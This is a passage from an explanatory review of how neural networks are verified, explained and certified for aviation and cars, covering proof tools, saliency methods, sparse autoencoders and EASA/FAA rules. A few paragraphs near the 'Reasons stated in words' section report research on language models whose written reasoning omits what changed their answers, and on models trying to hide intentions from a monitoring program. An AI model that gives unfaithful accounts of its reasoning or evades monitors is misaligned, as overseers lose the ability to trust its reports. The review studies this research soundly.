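| Large image classifier (138 million weights) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Collins Aerospace supplied the networks, which estimate the remaining life of parts from sensor readings. The properties to be proved require, for example, that a moderate disturbance in a few readings does not change the estimate too much, or that certain ranges of readings lead to an estimate within an expected range. EASA and Collins examined the use of such proofs in certification in a 2023 joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), with the same kind of network as an example. The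 application suits formal methods because, as with ACAS Xu, the inputs have definite meanings.

The results for images are harder to interpret. Most of these cases concern local robustness, meaning that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to a small fixed amount. The large classifier did well although it has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, so size alone does not determine difficulty. No tool proved any of the road-sign cases, and the winner found 36 altered images that changed the label. The percentages do not carry over to other networks, because the organisers of several sets had removed easy cases. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found too little variety in the data and models that researchers used.

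Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this tends to make it less accurate. On a standard collection of small photographs, one such network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, the winning tool could also prove that the label would stay the same if the brightness of every pixel changed by 2 steps out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was provably robust on 35.5 per cent of the images and labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, an accuracy few manufacturers would accept for a detector in a car.

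An assessor also has to trust the verification software, which can itself contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, though its developers had written it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. The organisers had mostly excluded cases with known counterexamples from this set, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

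### Requirements that nobody can write as formulas

Proof tools need a mathematical definition of the inputs and the correct output, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Local robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but they cover only images almost identical to it. In one set of 100 problems, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tools still found counterexamples in 6 of them.

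A manufacturer could prove local robustness for thousands of photographs of pedestrians and still have no evidence about a woman pushing a bicycle, if none of the photographs resembled her. Zhao and colleagues conclude that local robustness can support a low-level claim about a network but not, by itself, a claim that the whole system is safe. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's second movement did not result from a wrong label, so no proof about labels would have prevented it.

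A partial solution is to use a second network that generates images. One set of cases in the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers connected it to a generator that produces the view from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two values for changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so engineers can write requirements about the aircraft's position. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. But the proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a fire engine on the taxiway if the generator cannot produce one.

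Closed-loop proofs have a similar limitation. In 2026, two tools settled all 80 cases about whether a small drone controlled by a network would remain stable. To make this possible, researchers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to imitate them. The proofs apply to this imitation, so engineers must show separately that it is close enough to the real drone.

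### The deployed arithmetic

Many proofs treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. If the computer does the subtraction first, 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000), the answer is 1. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and different processors may do them in different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change the output when two scores are almost equal.

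The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they recalculate the output with a fixed version of a standard program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case might still give a different result on another system. Some tools can allow for rounding in their proofs, including the third-placed tool, PyRAT, when it runs on an ordinary processor.

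The difference can be greater in an aircraft. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on limited avionics hardware, sometimes with less precise numbers. A proof about the original network does not automatically hold for the converted one. EASA expects applicants to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot check whether the converted network matches the original by examining the software or hardware items separately, so they have to assess this after integrating the network into the complete system.

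## Do explanation methods give certifiers and operators what they need?

Tests and proofs can establish that a network gives the right answer for certain inputs, but they do not explain the answer. Explanation methods try to do so. An assessor can spend weeks using them to find out whether a network recognises trucks by their shape or only by their flashing beacons, but a pilot or driver may have only seconds to decide whether to trust one output.

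### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an input that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. If a network's score is 3 times the brightness of pixel A plus half the brightness of pixel B, the gradient is 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so A gets the stronger colour. Some methods multiply the gradient by the brightness, so A gets zero if it is black. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the layers, and its maps look sharp and detailed.

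In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early and influential study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the maps each time. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once.

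"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels with over 95 per cent accuracy but could only guess on new images. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised its shape. Some heatmaps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. An assessor who finds a heatmap convincing may therefore just be recognising the object in the photograph.

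Other researchers have disputed how much the test with random weights proves. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that maps of pure noise score very well on it, because two unrelated patterns of noise never resemble each other. They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same during the test. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers cannot either, so the lake should stay blank whether the later weights are trained or random. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation identified the influential parts much better than the gradient methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided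 backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified version of the test.

These replies weaken the case against particular methods, but an explanation's appearance is still not a reliable guide. An assessor would have to test the chosen method on the network being certified, for example by covering the highlighted region and measuring how much the output changes.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For a network, the players are the inputs. Suppose a network calculates a risk score for an engine from its temperature and vibration. An engineer can find the effect of leaving out an input by replacing its reading with a typical value. The table shows the scores for one engine.

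| Actual readings used | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Temperature only | 30 |
| Vibration only | 20 |
| Both | 80 |

If the engineer adds the temperature first, the score rises by 20, from 10 to 30. Adding it after the vibration raises the score by 60, from 20 to 80. The Shapley value of the temperature is the average of the two, 40. Vibration adds 10 or 50, depending on the order, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 70, the whole difference between this engine's score and a typical engine's. Most of that difference arises only when both readings are unusual, but the engineer cannot tell this from the two Shapley values.

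Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the input features always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its values for a sum of two models are the sums of its values for each. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The proof covers any sufficiently flexible type of model, including neural networks.

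Suppose a network's only input is engine temperature, and its risk score is 20 at a typical temperature of 50 degrees and 70 at the actual temperature of 100. A complete method must attribute the full 50-point difference to temperature, however the score varies in between. The score could still be rising at 100 degrees, or it could have peaked at 90 degrees and started to fall, so an engineer cannot tell from this attribution whether slightly cooling the engine would lower the score.

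The theorem leaves open the possibility that these methods sometimes work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Here the engineer would calculate the score at 99 and 101 degrees. This is good advice for certification, where requirements usually concern specific behaviour, but it makes the explanation a form of testing.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed sensors that nearly always agree. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on the left sensor, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies mostly on the right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here: the ranking always puts one input above the other. A stable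 ranking would be the same for both networks, so it would have to be wrong about one of them. The paper gives a four-line proof and verifies it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

An assessor of a frozen model can do without stability, because only one network will fly. But a ranking for that network may not apply to the next version, even if the developer retrains it on the same data, so the analysis has to start again with every update.

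Even a value that correctly measures an input's influence on the output is easy to misread. Suppose one microphone records a warning sound plus engine noise, and another records only the engine noise. A network can subtract the second signal from the first to isolate the warning. The second microphone then has a large influence on the output, although its signal contains no information about the warning. An assessor who sees a large value for that microphone might suspect that the network relies on an irrelevant input, when it is correctly using that input to remove noise.

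### Finding faults in training data

Developers can still use imperfect explanations to find faults, because they can confirm each suspicion by other means. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to a collection of emotional speech so that a network would learn to rely on them. They then used an explanation method that silences parts of a recording and measures the effect on the output. It located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a network trained on the original recordings, the method highlighted the word "great" in a happy sentence, but it also gave the cough some importance. The explanations for the two networks therefore differed only in degree, and the researchers already knew to look for coughs.

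Ordinary heatmaps cover only the input, but the cause of an error is often in the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link an output to specific regions of specific training images. They found training examples that led to wrong labels and networks that relied on a small patch in the image, a shortcut that conventional heatmaps had not exposed. If the training images serve as the specification, this method comes closest of any discussed here to traceability. An engineer could trace a mistake about a truck back to the photographs in which every truck had a beacon. However, the method identifies images that influenced the network, which nobody wrote down as a requirement.

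An assessor can reject a network because of a single confirmed shortcut. Sensible heatmaps cannot establish that a network has no shortcuts, however many are produced, because each covers only one input. The limits on testing therefore apply to heatmaps too.

### Probes, autoencoders and circuits

Other methods examine the activations inside the network. One is the concept probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from these activations. To find out whether a layer of a runway network represents vehicles, an engineer would collect images with and without vehicles, record the layer's activations for each and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about vehicles. Later layers may ignore this information, so the engineer would also have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether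 the output changes.

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to find the features without a list. It approximates the activations x as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength z:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so each state is a mixture of only a few features. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many directions as neurons in the layer.

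In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would correctly decode the state (0.5, 0.87) as an aircraft plus a vehicle. But an aircraft, a vehicle and a person together gave the state (0, 0), which it would decode as an empty runway because that requires no features. Because the autoencoder favours descriptions with few features, it resolves ambiguous states in favour of the ordinary explanation. This is usually right, but it fails in the rare combinations that worry certifiers.

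*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features when the true features are known. It used artificial activations of 100 numbers, each generated from about 20 of 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, one of four types of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

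The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect scores. For the interpretability score, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes it, and another copy uses the description to predict which of 100 further passages will activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. In a test of whether editing features could change one fact about a city without changing others, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

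These figures exaggerate how well randomness performs. The restricted directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoders reproduced 58 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for the normal version, and were clearly worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders. For an assessor, this means that a list of features with plausible descriptions and good scores may still omit most of what the network represents.

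Circuit analysis tries to establish how features or neurons combine to produce an output. Experiments that remove parts of a network or swap activations between runs can support a causal claim about one behaviour, but thousands of different explanations may pass the same experiments, as with the XOR network. The results are also incomplete in large models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that their circuit-tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The remaining prompts would most concern an assessor looking for unintended behaviour.

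### Proposals for certification

Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the parts of a model defined meanings from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first estimates a list of named concepts, such as "vehicle on runway", and then calculates its advice only from those estimates. An assessor can read the final step and test each concept separately. However, the part that turns pixels into concepts is usually an ordinary neural network, so its errors are no easier to predict.

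The Self-Enforcing Network, which its developers have applied to machinery safety, avoids opaque weights altogether. It has only two layers. Experts enter a value for the link between each input and each possible result, along with a factor for the importance of the input, and the network calculates each weight as

weight = learning rate × expert's value × importance factor.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 1 and a factor of 0.5, the weight is 0.05. Anyone can trace this weight back to the expert's entry. Shapley values are also easy to calculate, because each input contributes separately to the result.

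In the machinery application, the network classifies whether another AI system is suitable for a safety function. Experts used 44 requirements, such as hazard analysis, robustness and explainability, to describe ideal profiles for SIL 1, 2 and 3 and for an unsuitable system. A developer rates a system on the same requirements, and the network finds the closest profile. In the published examples, a rule-based program reached SIL 3, a simple deterministic network with built-in explanations reached SIL 2, and a deep network without explanations was classified as unsuitable. For a deep network with some work on explanations, one calculation gave SIL 1 and the other "unsuitable".

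These results largely repeat the experts' opinions, because their ideal SIL 3 profile already gave deep learning a value of 0 and simple explainable networks 0.4. The developers acknowledge that they did not consult a broad group of experts and that the ratings may be subjective. The method can make a checklist easier to follow, but it does not produce evidence about the system under review. Experts also could not enter the weights of a camera network by hand, pixel by pixel.

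The European project SAFEXPLAIN addresses deep learning, with case studies on cars, trains and space. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes plans to combine explanations with traceability and indications of whether to trust a prediction. The project also develops standard safety designs for different uses of deep learning, so that the level of protection around a network depends on how critical its task is. The project's certification experts and independent assessors are meant to review the results. Their reviews would be more useful to a certifier than another score for explanation quality, provided the assessors explain which safety claims they accepted and why.

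SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) gives explanations a more limited role. SafeTRANS, a German research network for transport safety, prepared it with companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen. In the roadmap, design methods and analysis establish that a system is safe. Explanations give reasons for the actions or advice of a system already assumed to be safe, and separate research examines whether people understand those reasons. On this view, a manufacturer could not make up for missing safety evidence with a good explanation.

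### Reasons stated in words

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences, and some experimental driving systems generate a written reason before they plan a path. A sentence such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is approaching the kerb" is much easier to understand than a heatmap. But the sentence is a learned output, like the action, and may not describe what caused the action.

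In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases in which the hint made the model change its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An assessor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the reason for the change.

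Another Anthropic experiment compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal calculation. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described is valid, but the explanation did not match the internal calculation.

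In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues reported that removing the written reasoning from their driving models changed the planned path little, while removing information about the car's own motion and route changed it a lot. The paths therefore seemed to depend mostly on this information and not on the stated reasons. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from the same year, to make its reasons and actions agree more often. Agreement is useful because a mismatch can serve as a warning, but the reasons and actions can agree without the reasons causing the actions.

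Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitoring program when a task was hard enough to require written intermediate steps. This finding supports using written reasoning as one source of warnings, but is less relevant to a driving model that can plan a path almost as well without it.

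### What explanations do for users

An explanation helps an operator only if it is correct and the operator draws the right conclusion from it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how these two conditions are connected, using 200 participants. Each participant saw graphs with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had based its decision on, and had to predict whether the AI would choose class A or B. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then judged 20 more without it. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped with the region the AI really used by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

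Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately when its explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well were wrong about which pattern the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their results only when the explanations were fully correct. An operator given a slightly incorrect explanation might therefore overestimate how well they understand the AI.

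The participants were not trained operators, and the graphs were artificial so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A pilot would know much more about an aircraft than they knew about the graphs. But expertise can also hide the problem, because a skilled user may succeed by recognising the object and ignoring the explanation. Baer and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies with photographs found little connection between heatmap quality and people's performance. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right.

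*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that heatmaps, even faithful and simple ones, did not help people understand a model when the possible answers looked alike. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network detected there. If an image shows a person pushing a bicycle, the heatmap might highlight the same pixels whether the network classified the person as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

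Researchers who study cockpits, control rooms and ships use "transparency" in a different sense, to mean showing people an automated system's planned actions, the reasons for them and the predicted outcomes. In a 2022 systematic review of 17 experiments on such displays, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that more transparent displays tended to improve people's awareness of the situation and their performance without adding to their workload. The benefit was clearest when people had to accept or reject a system's proposals or supervise its work, and it varied with the task and the design of the display.

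Joseph Mercado and colleagues published an experiment in 2016 in which 30 participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles and chose between plans that a software agent proposed. When participants had more information about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, they accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones. Their trust in the agent increased, but their workload and response times did not. Designers want this effect, since the extra trust came with better judgement.

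Another experiment from 2016, by Julia Wright and colleagues, shows that more information can also do harm. Participants guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent whose advice was right only 66 per cent of the time. When the agent gave its reasons, they performed better and accepted less bad advice. When the display added more detail about the reasoning, their performance fell and they again accepted more bad advice.

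In such experiments, the researchers usually write the displayed reasons themselves or take them from an agent whose rules they know. A manufacturer cannot assume the same benefit from a heatmap or a generated sentence, which may misrepresent the network's calculation. To claim that benefit, the manufacturer would have to test the actual network with trained operators, including cases where both the output and the explanation are wrong.

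## What do the new rules for learned components require?

Aviation authorities are already setting conditions for neural networks, although nobody can reliably interpret one. In Europe, EASA started with general guidance and is turning it into formal specifications. In the United States, the FAA works out with each applicant what evidence is needed. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. Both authorities accept that existing methods are not sufficient for learned components, and both are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

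### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. The table takes its four levels from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The sub-levels come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the agency's latest draft guidance. The examples are illustrations, not EASA rulings.

| Level | Division of work | Possible example |
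|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data |
| 1A | AI sharpens what a person perceives | Enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2A | AI acts automatically to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it | Adjusting the autopilot under supervision |
| 2B | AI and a person work towards a shared goal, and the person can override it | Sharing air traffic control tasks |
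| 3A | AI decides, and a distant person can step in when alerted | Drone flight with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | AI decides with no person involved | Drone flight with no supervisor |

EASA's requirements depend on both a system's AI level and its assurance level. The two are separate, and the assurance level depends on how bad a failure could be. A Level 1 system only advises, but it could still need strict assurance if pilots could not notice bad advice in time.

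For now, EASA will accept a learned component only if it contains no items at assurance level A or B, so C is the strictest level allowed. A developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA also accepts only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers and stops learning before it enters service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these limits reflect a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques, and EASA will reconsider them as the techniques improve.

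### Learning assurance

EASA's main substitute for reading the code is learning assurance, which it defines as "planned and systematic actions" to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

EASA originally reasoned, as quoted in Aviation Today (2021), that assurance had to shift towards the data and the learning process, and that the hardest task was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data. The agency wanted to open the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable", which allows for a component that nobody fully understands.

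The concept comes from a 2020 joint study by EASA and Daedalean, which Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported at the time. EASA drew on that study and its sequel, by Cima and colleagues, when it drafted its first guidance in 2021.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, as quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The evidence that a network meets its requirements is statistical. A developer can show that a network found 9,990 of the 10,000 vehicles in a set of test images, but cannot point to the weights that implement the requirement to find vehicles. A frozen model still normally gives the same output for the same input, so *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes too far when it infers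 from the quote that neural networks break this assumption behind DO-178C.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to those of its systems and components, and the right side runs back up through the tests at each stage. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The W also dates from the 2020 work with Daedalean.

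Suppose a developer wants a camera system that warns pilots of vehicles on a runway. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the whole system. For example, it might have to find 99.9 per cent of vehicles within a kilometre in daylight.
2. They define the component's operational design domain, then collect, label and check images and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
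3. They design the network and train it.
4. They verify the trained model on the test images, which played no part in training.
5. They convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. They check that the converted model behaves like the trained one, and that the component and then the whole system meet their requirements.

The first four steps form the V for learning, and the last two belong to the V for implementation. Nobody can trace the result of step 3 to a requirement, so the checks before and after training have to supply most of the assurance.

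EASA prefers not to depend on the training software. A developer who wants credit for a training process that reliably produces safe models must have the training tools qualified, meaning formally shown to be fit for that use. Otherwise, the assessor concentrates on the frozen model that training produces. If the developer later changes the aircraft hardware that runs the model, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and the developer must first analyse which evidence the change affects.

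The new rules still require traceability, but in a different form. Developers must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data through preparation and training to the installed file. If the runway system missed a truck, an investigator could identify the model version, the training run and the training images, and might find that every truck in those images had a flashing beacon. Engineers would still have to confirm by experiment that the beacons explained the mistake.

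### Showing that the data cover the conditions

EASA wants the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, to guide the choice of data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* explains. Applicants must show that their data represent these conditions and that their verification covers all of them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method that EASA suggests. It divides the range of conditions into small cells (hypercubes) and checks how much data each cell contains and how stable the model is there.

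For the runway camera, engineers might start with distance, viewing angle, sunlight and visibility. If they divided each into ten bands, they would have 10⁴, or 10,000, cells. To be 95 per cent confident that the network misses no more than one vehicle in a hundred in each cell, they would need about 300 test images per cell without a miss, by the 3/n rule, or three million in total. With ten conditions instead of four, they would have ten billion cells and need three trillion images. Engineers can merge cells or rule out impossible combinations, but the number of images still grows very quickly with each added condition.

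The cells also cover only conditions that somebody thought to list. If nobody had made the beacon one of the dimensions, a truck with a broken beacon on a clear afternoon would fall in the same cell as a truck with a working one. The test images might be numerous and evenly spread, yet show only trucks with working beacons.

Applicants must also choose suitable performance measures and apply them to independent data that reflect real operations. To assess robustness, they test the component under small disturbances, such as noise, and under adverse and abnormal conditions. EASA requires quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are difficult to establish for the reasons described earlier.

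According to mefby, the latest draft guidance calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor of a network can ask whether an output occurred within the conditions that the developer declared and tested, whereas an assessor of conventional software can ask which rule produced it. The question about conditions is much easier to answer, but the answer doesn't explain why the network produced the output. EASA accepts that nobody can check every possible behaviour of a learned system and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty.

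### What must be explained, and to whom

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. The information must have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time. EASA distinguishes development explainability, which is for engineers, assessors and accident investigators, from operational explainability, which is for users such as pilots.

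For the runway system, engineers might need evidence that the network responds to a vehicle's shape and not to its beacon. Pilots would need a short warning that gives the vehicle's position and perhaps the system's confidence. Investigators would need recorded images and outputs to reconstruct an accident. EASA asks for such recording so that the manufacturer can also monitor the system in service and keep its safety assessment up to date.

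A developer can choose a network that is easier to interpret, produce heatmaps, or extract approximate rules from the network. EASA's guidance allows all of these, but its definition of explainability also requires the information to be reliable. Some heatmaps barely change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, so an applicant could not meet that requirement just by producing a heatmap.

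If the model's internal logic cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk, so full understanding is not a condition of approval. For example, a conventional runtime monitor might compare the camera system's output with another sensor's. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors among the methods under consideration.

The current version of the guidance, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, was published in March 2024 and has 283 pages. About 38 of them cover learning assurance, eight each cover development explainability and operational explainability, and only two cover reducing AI safety risks by additional measures. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the general approach, in which most of the evidence concerns data, training and tests.

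The agency lists the "limits to human comprehension" of these systems among the challenges. It has also noticed that aviation's strict standards are pushing some applicants back towards symbolic AI, which reasons from knowledge that people have written down. Such a system is easier to inspect than a deep network, but it still draws conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance.

Pilots' associations want a stricter rule. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, quotes the European Cockpit Association (ECA) as calling "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The ECA argues that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of understanding. In their joint position paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the ECA and the international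 pilots' federation IFALPA also call for transparent and explainable systems and want people to keep full control.

Taken literally, ECA's test would rule out nearly all deep networks, because engineers can record the processing but cannot fully understand it. EASA's approach would allow some of them at lower levels. ECA and EASA agree more closely about the pilot's role. EASA warns that a person "in the loop" also needs training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors. In Tempe, Uber's operator was in the loop and had a brake pedal, but the software did not warn her when it began its one-second delay.

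### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not binding. It describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants and lets the agency apply those expectations to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual certification problem. EASA can also impose a special condition, an additional requirement for a feature that existing rules do not cover. Other authorities have borrowed from the guidance; for example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition on machine learning refers to the first version of the concept paper.

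On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first formal step towards rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a form of soft law. These would cover AI Levels 1 and 2 in general terms, and EASA hopes the framework will later also serve areas of aviation that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does not require it to cover.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on a drone regulation website, gives the fullest public outline of the articles. According to the summary, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn in operation, and combinations of symbolic AI and machine learning with a high safety impact. It also excludes AI tools that check other work without independent human checks. Developers would rate each hazard from H1 (deaths)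 to H5 (no safety impact) and estimate its likelihood. The rating and likelihood would together determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. In the website's example, an automatic taxiing system with an H3 hazard would need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

EASA confirmed to Halldale that it intends to limit the criticality of AI systems at first and to prohibit learning in operation where safety is at stake. Developers could still retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change process. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records.

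The proposal has not become a rule. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management. When the consultation opened, EASA planned this second proposal for 2026 (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*).

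On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap.

Certification normally considers the harm a component could do if it failed, but not the harm it might prevent. According to mefby, EASA's draft proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for AI systems that make operations safer overall, which could reduce the amount of evidence they need. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, could not go below a set minimum and would need approval from an EASA board. Developers could gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without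 affecting them.

If the runway camera prevented 20 collisions for each one it caused, there would be a strong case for installing it quickly, and the proposed reduction would make that cheaper. But the developer would have to estimate how many collisions the system would prevent and cause before it had influenced any landings, and a rare failure might never appear in shadow operations. The reduced level would also mean less scrutiny of the component whose failures are hardest to predict.

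The draft describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3 systems. A remote person can intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can monitor it instead. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Whether a machine can provide human oversight is open to dispute, and an oversight system built from a network similar to the one it monitors might make the same mistakes.

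### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out seven principles, but the agency has no equivalent of EASA's long list of objectives. One principle is to use existing aviation processes unless they are clearly inadequate. Another is to start with lower-risk uses such as cargo flights, drones and advisory functions. A third is to avoid treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and develop the system.

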